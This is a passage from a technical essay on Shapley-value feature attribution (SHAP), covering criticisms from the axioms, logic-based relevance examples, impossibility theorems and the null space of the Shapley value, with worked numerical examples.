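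Symmetry and efficiency are responsible for part of this. Symmetry gives B and C equal scores, and efficiency makes the three scores add up to 6. These two axioms alone would still permit scores of 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which leave A's score unchanged. The balanced contributions condition explains why the Shapley value lowers it. In a game with only B and C, each would get 2. When A joins, C's score falls by 0.33, to 1.67. The condition requires C's arrival to lower A's score by the same amount, from 3 to 2.67. This is a reasonable principle for people competing for a payment, but it is hard to see why a duplicate column should lower the score of an unrelated feature.

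If B and C are exact copies, the analyst should have treated them as one player, with a score of 3. Most overlap in real data is partial, however, and the axioms include no rule for how strongly two features must correlate before we should merge them.

Interventional averaging avoids the split in some cases. If the model uses only A and B, C gets 0. If A and B are also independent, they keep their scores of 3. But another model could use C in place of B and make the same predictions for every real person. Its explanation would give 3 to C and 0 to the sensitive feature B, which is worse for the auditor than 1.67.

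Another proposal, by Christopher Frye and colleagues, relaxes symmetry and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C in this example, three orders have B before C, and averaging over them gives C nothing, B 3.33 and A 2.67. Kumar and colleagues also give C nothing, but they say A and B keep their original scores of 3, which is true only if C must also come after A. Their objection to the proposal is that the results become sensitive to how much the analyst knows about causes.

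### Interactions and single-feature shares

Efficiency leaves no remainder and each feature gets only one number, so any effect that depends on several features together must be included in their individual scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask why anyone would expect importance to add up this way when features interact. They write about population importance, where the total is how well the features predict an outcome, but their question applies to single predictions too. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. The product example shows why this is hard to answer, since each feature's score of 2/3 is an average of contributions that are always either 0 or 2.

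A year after their first paper, the same four researchers proposed a way to measure how much the scores leave out. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) begins with two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, whose features are independent and average zero. At x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, both models output 3 and give every feature a score of 1. If x₂ rises to 2, the first model's output rises by 1 and the second's by 2, but a user who sees only the scores can't tell the two models apart.

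Their next example is more troubling. A university scores applicants with f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits applicants who score above 0. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man with the same application scores 2 and is admitted. If g and d are independent and average zero, the average score is 0. Fixing either g or d at 1 raises the average to 1, and fixing both at 1 brings it back to 0. For the woman, gender and department therefore each contribute 1 when fixed first and −1 when fixed second, so both have a Shapley value of 0.

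A Shapley residual keeps information that this average loses. The four sets of features can be drawn as the corners of a square, where each edge stands for adding one feature. We write gender's marginal contribution on the two edges where gender joins, and 0 on the two edges where department joins. In any real game, both routes from the empty set to the full set must give the same total, since they start and finish at the same values. But gender's numbers give 1 + 0 = 1 if gender joins first and 0 − 1 = −1 if department joins first. We then find the four numbers that give equal totals on both routes and have the smallest sum of squared differences from gender's numbers.

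| Step | Gender's contribution | Closest consistent numbers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender joins the empty set | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Department joins gender | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Department joins the empty set | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender joins department | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Along either route, the consistent numbers add up to 0, which is gender's Shapley value. Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst had proved that this procedure always produces the Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues' contribution was to use the residual in the last column, which other explanations discard. Its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 1 here. If a feature adds the same amount whichever features came before it, its numbers are already consistent and the residual is zero. A long residual is a warning that the score does not describe the feature acting by itself.

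Kumar and colleagues also tried this on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The average prediction is 0.24. For one instance, with a light reading of 320 at hour 10, fixing only the light reading raises the prediction to 0.40, fixing only the hour raises it to 0.25, and fixing both lowers it to 0.01. Light therefore contributes +0.16 if it is fixed first and −0.24 if it is fixed second, and its score is the average, −0.04. A user would probably conclude that light hardly mattered, although it had two large effects in opposite directions. Light had a large residual for a cluster of similar instances.

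With conditional averaging, residuals also reflect correlation between features. For the model x₁ + 3x₂, with both features at 1 and a correlation of α between them, the scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and each residual has length 2α. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores are nearly equal, at 1.9 and 2.1, even though one coefficient is three times the other.

Computing residuals exactly requires the value of every set of features, which restricts them to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that people may misread them just as they misread Shapley values. A residual also gives the user a reason to distrust a score of 0 but doesn't show what the score should have been.

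Efficiency is not the only reason the scores lose information. Three features form seven non-empty sets, and three numbers cannot in general record the values of all seven. The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency but still gives gender 0 in the admissions example, because with two features it averages the same contributions as the Shapley value, 1 and −1. Leave-one-out does better there and gives gender −1, but it gives 0 to both inputs in "1 OR 1".

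The choice of output also matters in the admissions example. The game explains the numerical score f, and the applicant's score of 0 happens to equal the average. Suppose we explain the decision instead, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. Half of applicants are admitted. Fixing only gender or only department leaves that rate unchanged, and fixing both lowers it to 0. Gender and department now get −0.25 each, so the explanation shows that gender counted against the applicant. The axioms are the same in both games, so this example works much better as a warning against explaining the wrong number than as a criticism of the axioms.

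### What the dummy axiom covers

The formal dummy axiom applies only to a feature whose marginal contribution to every set is zero. This is much weaker than the axiom as stated in words, which is easy to accept. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version, in which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. But a feature can have no influence on the prediction being explained and still contribute to some sets, so the formal axiom does not cover it.

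Suppose a rental company charges $4 when a customer returns a car late without having bought a waiver. Half of all customers are late, half buy the waiver, and the two are independent, so the average charge is $1. A customer who was late but had the waiver pays nothing, and would have paid nothing if she had been on time. Fixing only her lateness raises the average charge from $1 to $2, while fixing it after the waiver leaves the charge at $0. Lateness therefore gets a score of +0.50, the average of the two changes, and the waiver gets −1.50. Most customers would find it odd to read that lateness added 50 cents to a bill of zero, although the score could be defended on the grounds that lateness raised the expected charge before we knew about the waiver. The dummy axiom does not prevent this result.

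Verdinelli and Wasserman, writing about population importance, raise the related question of why a feature's performance in models that predict badly should matter. The Shapley axioms refer to every submodel, meaning every model built from some of the features, and most submodels predict badly. For a single prediction, the corresponding worry is that the axioms refer to sets in which most of the features are unknown, although the applicant and the lender know them all.

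With conditional averaging, the dummy axiom doesn't guarantee a score of zero even for a feature that the model never uses. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and that the model outputs x₁. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, fixing x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, so the unused feature gets a score of 0.3 and x₁ gets 0.7. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, found the same effect in population importance, using simulated data with this correlation. Under the value function they study, they note, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features. They propose that importance should be zero exactly when a feature adds no information to what the others already provide.

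Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should get credit, a dispute Kumar and colleagues call the indirect influence debate. Merrick and Taly regard such credit as paradoxical and prefer interventional averaging, which always gives unused features zero. Philip Adler and colleagues had earlier argued that a feature has influence if it can be predicted from the others. Such credit would then be useful because it can reveal that a lender uses postcode as a stand-in for race. The dummy axiom is consistent with both positions because each side applies it to a different game.

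*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) summarizes a general reply that Chen and others published in 2020. They argued that the overall approach is sound, but users have to work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem. This answers the dispute about unused features well, because there the two kinds give different scores for different purposes. It doesn't help with the product, the admissions example or the rental charge, where the features are independent, so both kinds give the same scores.

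Interventional averaging satisfies the stronger version of the dummy axiom, but it can test the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is always the product of the other two. To find the value of the first two features, the method holds them fixed and draws the third at random, which breaks that relationship. The model's output on the resulting inputs may be unrelated to how it treats real cases, but it still affects the scores. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminate on a protected feature when the input looks real but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

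## The case from logic that decisive features can score zero

In the rental example, lateness got a positive score even though it could not have changed the bill. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, who use formal logic to explain models, have used examples like this to argue against SHAP scores. In their most extreme examples, the feature that determines the prediction scores exactly 0, and features that made no difference to it get all the credit.

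### Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the scores with explanations that select a set of features instead of scoring each one. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if f(y) = f(x) for every possible input y that matches x on S. In the rental example, the waiver is sufficient by itself because a customer who has it pays nothing, whether she is late or on time.

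The set of all features is always sufficient, which makes it useless as an explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore look for minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if we remove any feature, and call them abductive explanations. An abductive explanation explains why the model made this prediction, and one can write it as a rule, such as "if the customer has a waiver, the charge is $0". A contrastive explanation explains why the model did not predict something else. It is a minimal set of features whose values we could change, while keeping the others fixed, to get a different prediction.

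For example, suppose a model has three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. When all three are 1, the output is 1. The set {x₁, x₂} guarantees this output because x₁ selects x₂, and {x₂, x₃} guarantees it because both values that x₁ could select are 1. There are two contrastive explanations, because changing either x₂ alone or x₁ and x₃ together makes the output 0. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, because a set left unchanged would still guarantee the old prediction.

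Exactly the same features therefore appear in both kinds of explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. All three features are relevant in the case above. If x₂ is 0 instead, the output is 0, the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, and x₃ is irrelevant.

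SHAP gives a set of features a value by averaging the model's outputs over all inputs that match the instance on those features. Under the logical definition, the set is sufficient only if those outputs are all the same. *Explainability is NOT a Game* uses a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1, and an instance where all four are 0 and the prediction is 0. Fixing the last two features leaves four inputs, one of which has an output of 1, so the set has a value of 1/4 and is not sufficient. Fixing the last three leaves two inputs, both with an output of 0, so the set has a value of 0 and is sufficient.

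Once a set of features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction, its value equals the prediction, and adding more features doesn't change it. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a SHAP score therefore comes entirely from sets that don't guarantee the prediction. Adding an irrelevant feature to one of these sets can't make it sufficient, but it can still raise or lower the average output, so the feature can have a nonzero score.

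Huang and Marques-Silva expect an irrelevant feature to score 0 and a relevant feature to score something other than 0. The switch's Shapley scores violate both requirements if all eight inputs are equally likely. When x₂ = 0 and the other two features are 1, the irrelevant x₃ scores 1/8, because learning that x₃ = 1 raises the average output unless we already know x₁. When all three are 1, the relevant x₁ scores 0 because its effects cancel. Learning x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if we know only x₂, lowers it by 1/4 if we know only x₃, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

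The first requirement is stronger than the dummy axiom, which did not stop lateness from getting a score in the rental example.

### A model with four possible inputs

A score of 0 for the switch is not very disturbing, because flipping x₁ alone would leave the output at 1. The next example is harder to defend. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a family of models that includes it.

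| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees it, and x₂ matters only when x₁ = 0. So {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set, and x₂ is irrelevant.

Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its score, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 1/2, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its score is 1/4.

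The features are independent, so interventional and conditional averaging give the same scores. The scores are also exact, so sampling error is not the cause. In the general version of the model, the two outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, for any nonzero α. The scores are then 0 for x₁ and α for the irrelevant feature x₂, so the gap between them can be as large as we like. The table above uses α = 1/4.

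The score of exactly 0 is a coincidence, since it requires x₂ to be 1 in exactly half of the population. If 40 percent of cases have x₂ = 1, the scores are 0.05 for x₁ and 0.30 for x₂. The misranking is much less sensitive to this proportion, because x₂ has the larger score as long as fewer than three quarters of cases have x₂ = 1.

### The honors student

Another of their examples is a decision tree that we can read as a college's prediction of how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Its three features are whether she is an honors student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. The tree predicts 1 activity for every honors student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for urban arts students, 4 for non-urban arts students, and 0 for those who study humanities or sciences.

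The instance is an urban honors student in the sciences, and the prediction is 1. Her honors status guarantees this, so her household and her field are irrelevant. If all twelve combinations of values are equally likely, the average prediction is 17/12. The table shows how learning her honors status changes the average, depending on what we already know.

| Already known | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
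|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Urban | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| Urban and sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

(In Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, one table misprints the average for "urban" as 10/12, but 5/3 is correct and appears elsewhere in the same paper.)

The two negative rows contribute −1/4 in total and the two positive rows contribute +1/4, so honors status scores 0. The urban household scores 0.083 because learning it first raises the average from 17/12 to 5/3, while learning it later has no effect. Studying sciences scores −0.5. Non-honors science students do no activities, so learning her field lowers the average to 1/2 unless we already know that she is an honors student.

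Ranking the features by the size of their scores puts her field of study first, her household second, and her honors status last, with a score of zero. But if she switched from sciences to arts, the tree would still predict 1. Only losing her honors status could change the prediction.

The scores also depend on the tree's predictions for students who are nothing like her. Suppose it predicted 2 activities for non-honors arts students from non-urban households and 3 for those from urban ones, instead of 4 and 7. Our student's features and prediction would stay the same, but honors status would score 0.28, sciences −0.22 and the urban household 0.03, so the decisive feature would rank first. If the two predictions are a and b, honors status scores 1/2 − (a + 2b)/36, which is exactly 0 for 4 and 7. Larger predictions make it negative.

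### Eight kinds of failure

Huang and Marques-Silva first listed four ways that scores and relevance can disagree, and the list has since grown to eight. In the table, "larger" means larger in absolute value.

| Issue | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | Lateness in the rental charge |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | x₂ in the four-input model |
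| I3 | A relevant feature scores 0 | The switch when all three features are 1 |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same explanation | The four-input model |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | The alarm described below |
| I6 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores with the same sign | The student tree with 2 and 3 in place of 4 and 7 |
| I7 | I2 and I6 occur for the same pair of features | The four-input model when 40 percent of cases have x₂ = 1 |
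| I8 | Every relevant feature scores 0 and every irrelevant one does not | The student tree |

Issues I5 and I8 are much more serious than I1 and I3, because someone who trusts the ranking will start with the wrong feature. I1 may only mean that a feature matters for other cases, and the switch shows that I3 can be reasonable.

For an example of I5, imagine an alarm that rings only if it is switched on and exactly one of three windows is open. The alarm is on, all three windows are closed, and it is silent. The closed windows guarantee the silence, and whether the alarm is on is irrelevant. If every combination is equally likely, the alarm rings in 3 out of 16 cases. Each closed window scores −0.12, and the alarm being on scores +0.17, the largest score of the four. (The model is Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*; the windows are only a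 way to picture it.)

The positive sign makes some sense, since an alarm is more likely to ring when it is on, but the user wanted to know why it was silent. In the previous section, explaining the university's decision instead of the underlying number made the scores sensible. That doesn't help here, because the alarm's output is already a yes-or-no decision.

### Existence proofs for larger models

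Huang and Marques-Silva found their first examples by computer search over functions of a few variables, which left open whether the problem also occurs in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that it does by constructing examples with arbitrarily many features. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper in 2023, but the main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

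The construction for I1 starts with two functions g and h of the same features, with outputs of 0 or 1. The function h is 1 whenever g is 1, and also for at least one other input. The model adds a feature z and outputs h when z = 1 and g when z = 0. The chosen instance has z = 1, and both functions output 0 there.

The new feature z is irrelevant. Any set of features that holds h at 0 also holds g at 0, because g can't be 1 when h is 0. So if a sufficient set includes z, the set is still sufficient without it.

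The score of z is still positive. Before we learn z, the average output is halfway between the averages of g and h, and afterwards it is the average of h. Learning z therefore adds half the difference between the two averages. This difference is never negative, whatever else we know, and it is positive when we know nothing else. The score is a weighted average of these contributions, so it must be above 0. With g = "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", h = "x₁ is 1" and an instance where x₁ = x₂ = 0, the score of z is 1/12.

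The construction for I3 is a larger version of the switch. It takes any non-constant function, copies it with new features, and adds a feature that selects between the original and the copy. At an instance where the original and the copy have matching values, every set of known features has a counterpart in which the original features and their copies are swapped. Adding the selector to these two sets has equal and opposite effects, and the sets have the same weight, so the selector's score is 0. The alarm gives I5 for three or more windows.

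Létoffé and colleagues add that issues I1 to I6 all still occur when we swap the model's 0s and 1s. The swap reverses the sign of every score but leaves the sufficient sets unchanged, so the issues affect predictions of 0 and 1 equally.

These proofs show that bad cases exist at every size, but not how often they occur. For most of the issues, Huang and Marques-Silva also prove a minimum number of functions that show the issue, but they describe these minimums as fairly loose. For I3 with five features, the minimum is 14 functions out of about 4.3 billion, and the true number could be far higher.

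### Smooth models

Létoffé and colleagues extend the argument from models that jump between a few values to models with continuous inputs and outputs. They first change the definition of sufficiency, because an output that can take any value will rarely stay exactly the same. They treat two outputs as the same prediction if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ.

They then look for examples among Lipschitz-continuous models, which have a fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Researchers value this property because it helps protect a model against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction.

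Their model has two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 2, and they explain the prediction at (1, 1). With α = 1/4, we can rewrite the model as f = 1 + (x₁ − 1)s, where s is a slope that depends on which region the input is in.

| | x₁ below 1 | x₁ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ at most 1 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
| x₂ above 1 | s = 7x₂ − 6 | s = 3 − x₂ |

If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. x₂ affects only how steeply the output changes as x₁ moves away from 1, so it is irrelevant to this prediction. With these slopes, the average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed at 1, and 1 with x₁ fixed at 1. These averages are the same as in the four-input model, so the scores are too: 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

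The output still has kinks where the regions meet. Létoffé and colleagues only sketch a way to smooth them out, by replacing the function near each kink with a polynomial that joins up with the rest and keeps the same average. A single polynomial, which is infinitely differentiable, is enough to give a decisive feature a score of 0. Take f = 1 + (x₁ − 1)²(1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²) with the same features and the same instance. Fixing x₁ = 1 again guarantees an output of 1. The average output is 2/3 with nothing fixed and 4/3 with x₂ fixed at 1, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/3.

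All these models have an instance whose decisive feature raises the average output in some contexts and lowers it by the same amount in others. Smoothness doesn't prevent this. A practical model with hundreds of features could also have such cases, but two-feature examples can't show that it has many. Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. The existence proofs alone don't justify a reassessment on that scale.

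### What the scores were explaining

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the scores in these examples correctly divide among the features the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and aren't meant to show which features guarantee the prediction. The student's prediction is 1 and the average is 17/12, so her scores have to add up to −5/12, and they do (0 + 0.083 − 0.5 = −0.417). Her honors status lowers the expected prediction compared with students in general and raises it compared with science students, and these effects average to 0. Her field of study scores −0.5 because the model predicts fewer activities than average for science students. That fact would be useful to someone who didn't know that she was an honors student.

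The examples also satisfy every axiom. Efficiency holds, no two features are interchangeable in the student tree, and every feature has at least one nonzero marginal contribution. The logical argument therefore doesn't show that the Shapley value is contradictory or that SHAP misapplies it.

This reply is right about what the formula calculates but less convincing about what users conclude from the scores. Létoffé and colleagues, citing Štrumbelj and Kononenko, take a score of 0 to mean that a feature has no importance for the prediction. Anyone who reads scores that way will misunderstand the student's prediction, and so will an adviser who wants to know what would change it.

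Their use of the word "misleading" needs some care, though. They define scores as misleading when an irrelevant feature doesn't score 0 or a relevant one does. By that definition the examples prove their point immediately, and the argument moves to whether relevance is the right standard. (They have also proposed a replacement game that meets it, in which a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.)

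They support the standard in three ways. They appeal to Occam's razor, since an explanation that includes an irrelevant feature is longer than necessary. They also note that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. Finally, the term "abductive explanation" connects their work to abduction, which is reasoning that looks for hypotheses to account for an observation.

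Some researchers dispute the connection between minimal sufficient sets and abduction. In logic-based abduction, an explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with it, implies an observation. Létoffé and colleagues respond that minimal sufficient sets fit this definition if the theory is a logical description of the model, the hypotheses are statements of the form "feature i keeps its value", and the observation is that the prediction stays the same. The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory because the instance itself satisfies them all, and a set of them implies the observation exactly when it is sufficient. Minimal sufficient sets fit the everyday idea of abduction less well, because a doctor who reasons from symptoms to a disease doesn't know the disease beforehand, whereas we know all the feature values from the start. The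 dispute has little bearing on SHAP, because the examples don't depend on what these sets are called.

A more serious difficulty is that relevance is a yes-or-no property that depends on the worst case. A feature that can change the prediction only in a one-in-a-million combination still counts as relevant. For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on the tolerance. Consider f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the instance (1, 1), where the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The SHAP scores are 1.5 and 0.5, which few people would object to. With a tolerance of 0, both features are relevant. With a tolerance of 1, fixing x₁ is sufficient, since the output can then only be 3 or 4. So x₂ is irrelevant and its score of 0.5 is an instance of I1, even though changing x₂ always changes the output by 1.

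## The case from impossibility theorems

The examples from logic count against SHAP only if an explanation should single out the features that guarantee a prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues do not rely on that assumption in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version in *PNAS*, January 2024). They let the user choose a question about the model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that, for several ordinary questions, no way of reading the scores is sure to beat random guessing.

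Their theorem covers any attribution method that is linear and complete (their term for efficient). These methods include interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the instance. The theorem does not use the symmetry or dummy axioms.

### Three models with the same score

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a lender's model uses only the number of years an applicant has lived at her current address. In the population, this number is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and our applicant has lived there for 5 years. Consider three models that all output 0.25 for anyone below 4 years or above 6. Between 4 and 6 years, model A rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6, model B falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4, and model C stays at 0.5.

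| | Output at 4.5 years | Output at 5 years | Output at 5.5 years | Average output | Score at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A fifth of the population falls between 4 and 6 years, where each model averages 0.5, so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. There is only one feature, so efficiency gives it the whole difference of 0.20. An applicant who sees this score can't tell whether staying a little longer would help her, hurt her or make no difference. (The jumps at 4 and 6 years aren't essential. A short ramp on each side would remove them, and a small change to the 0.25 would restore the average.)

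We can also produce any other score without changing the models' behavior between 4 and 6 years. If the output elsewhere is c instead of 0.25, the score is 0.4 − 0.8c, which is 0 for c = 0.5 and −0.2 for c = 0.75. The applicant's score is therefore independent of the model's behavior near her.

Linearity extends this to models with more features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses a narrower condition than the axiom, since it applies only to models that add up a separate function of each feature. In such a model, linearity allows us to explain each function by itself, and efficiency then fixes the answer:

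φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where fⱼ is the function of feature j. We can add functions of income, age and debt to all three models, and the score for years at the address will still be 0.20 in each.

The argument needs two assumptions. First, the lender's class of models must be rich enough that a model can behave in different ways near the applicant and still adjust its output elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, a positive score for an applicant who is above average on the feature means that the output rises with the feature. Second, the reference population must include people unlike the applicant, since otherwise the model would have nowhere else to adjust its output.

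### What "no better than guessing" means

In the theorem, the user runs a statistical test. She has two hypotheses about the model, for example that a longer stay would raise the output and that it would lower it. She uses the scores to pick one, by any rule she likes, including one that involves tossing a coin. We measure how often the rule is right on the worst model for which the first hypothesis is true, and how often it is right on the worst model for which the second is true.

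Models A and B give her identical scores, so if her rule answers "raise" with probability p for A, it does the same for B. It is then right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1. Her two worst-case success rates can't be higher than these, so they add up to at most 1. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three tasks. The first example above is about local model behavior, meaning how the output changes near the instance. The second task, algorithmic recourse, is advising a person on what they could change to get a better decision, which depends on telling A from B. The third is checking for spurious features, which the model shouldn't rely on, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A score of 0 can mislead here because a feature can get it both when the model ignores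 the feature and when the model uses it but its value happens to give an average output.

The phrase "random guessing" overstates what the theorem proves. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model uses a feature whenever the feature's interventional score is not 0. She is always right about models that ignore the feature, because their score is always 0. For models that use the feature, the score can still be 0, so her worst-case success rate on these models is 0. These two success rates sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss. But if the score is not 0, she can be certain that the feature has an effect somewhere in the population, which she could not learn from a coin toss.

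The theorem also concerns a single explanation. If the applicant could see the scores for people who have stayed 5.5 years, she would find 0.25 under model A, 0.15 under model B and 0.20 under model C, which would answer her question. For the same reason, Molnar's plots of many SHAP scores recover the curves of an additive model. But an applicant normally receives only her own scores.

### Asking the model directly

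Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to complete it. To find out whether another half year would help our applicant, the lender can change 5 to 5.5, keep her other features the same and run the model once. The result distinguishes the three models.

Broader questions take more model evaluations, but often not many. Suppose the lender wants to know whether any realistic change to a group of features would reverse a decision, and 5 percent of such changes would. If it tries 90 of them at random, the chance that none reverses the decision is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1 percent. Exact SHAP scores for ten features require the values of 1,024 sets of features, and each value is an average over many model outputs.

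They also ran experiments and report the results as ROC curves, which plot a method's hit rate against its false alarm rate as the user's threshold changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. They conclude that simple repeated evaluation can outperform many more complex attribution methods once the task is clear. The experiments matter because the theorem alone does not show whether trained models behave anything like A and B.

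Repeated evaluation has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which changes count as realistic, and if that choice is bad the results will be misleading, just as interventional averaging can be. It also requires access to the model, which a lender or a regulator may have but an applicant holding a letter doesn't, so she would have to rely on the lender to ask the question she cares about.

Models A, B and C define the same game. With the average subtracted, the empty set has value 0 and the set containing the feature has value 0.20 in all three. Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are additive in the features being tested, so their games also differ by at most a constant. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which aren't efficient in general, would also give 0.20. No rule that uses only the game could distinguish the models, whatever axioms it satisfied. The theorem is therefore a strong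 argument against expecting SHAP to describe local behavior, but a weak one against efficiency or linearity.

### Games that the Shapley value cannot see

A different loss does happen when the formula turns a game into scores. A game with n features consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty set of features, and the Shapley value reduces them to n. Because the formula is linear, the games that get a score of 0 for every feature form a space, called the null space, with 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions. This is 1 dimension for two features, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten. Two games have the same Shapley value exactly when their difference lies in this space. Kleinberg and Weiss based their 1985 analysis of the space, *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, on this fact.

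For two features, every game in the null space is a multiple of the game w with w({1}) = w({2}) = 1 and w({1, 2}) = 0. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so each feature's average contribution is 0. The university's scoring rule from the earlier example produces this game for the rejected woman, so her Shapley values are the same as they would be for a model that gives everyone 0.

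Larger null games work in much the same way. For any group T of at least two features, there is a null game in which a set is worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. The first member of T to arrive adds 1, the second subtracts 1, and no other feature changes the value. Each member is as likely to arrive first as second, so every feature's average contribution is 0. There are 2ⁿ − 1 − n such groups, and their games span the null space.

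Adding one of these games can change which feature decides a prediction. In the four-input model from the previous section, fixing x₁ = 1 guaranteed an output of 1, but x₁ scored 0 and x₂ scored 1/4. A second model ignores x₁ and outputs 1 if x₂ = 1 and 1/2 if x₂ = 0. The table compares the two models at the instance (1, 1), after subtracting each model's average output of 3/4.

| Features fixed | Four-input model | Model that ignores x₁ | Difference |
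|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The difference is a quarter of w. Both models therefore have the same prediction, the same average and the same scores, although x₁ guarantees the prediction in one and does nothing in the other. Unlike models A, B and C, these two models have different games, so a different rule could give them different scores. Leave-one-out gives −1/4 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ in the four-input model, and 0 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂ in the other, so in each model only the decisive feature gets a non-zero score.

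Models can produce these games. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, we can work backwards from any game to a model that produces it. The n + 1 numbers in a SHAP explanation, including the average output, would then have to summarize 2ⁿ separate outputs. How often trained models produce these games is an empirical question.

### Does linearity cause the loss?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue that linearity makes the null space too large. They are interested in ranking features. To compute the inclusion AUC of a ranking, we start with no features, add them one at a time in order of rank, and sum the values of the set after each addition. A ranking scores well if it puts the features that raise the value near the front.

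Adding a null game can change the best ranking. For example, we can start with an additive game in which three features are worth 3, 2 and 1, and add twice the null game for the group {2, 3}.

| Set | Additive game | Null game × 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {3} | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 0 | 6 |

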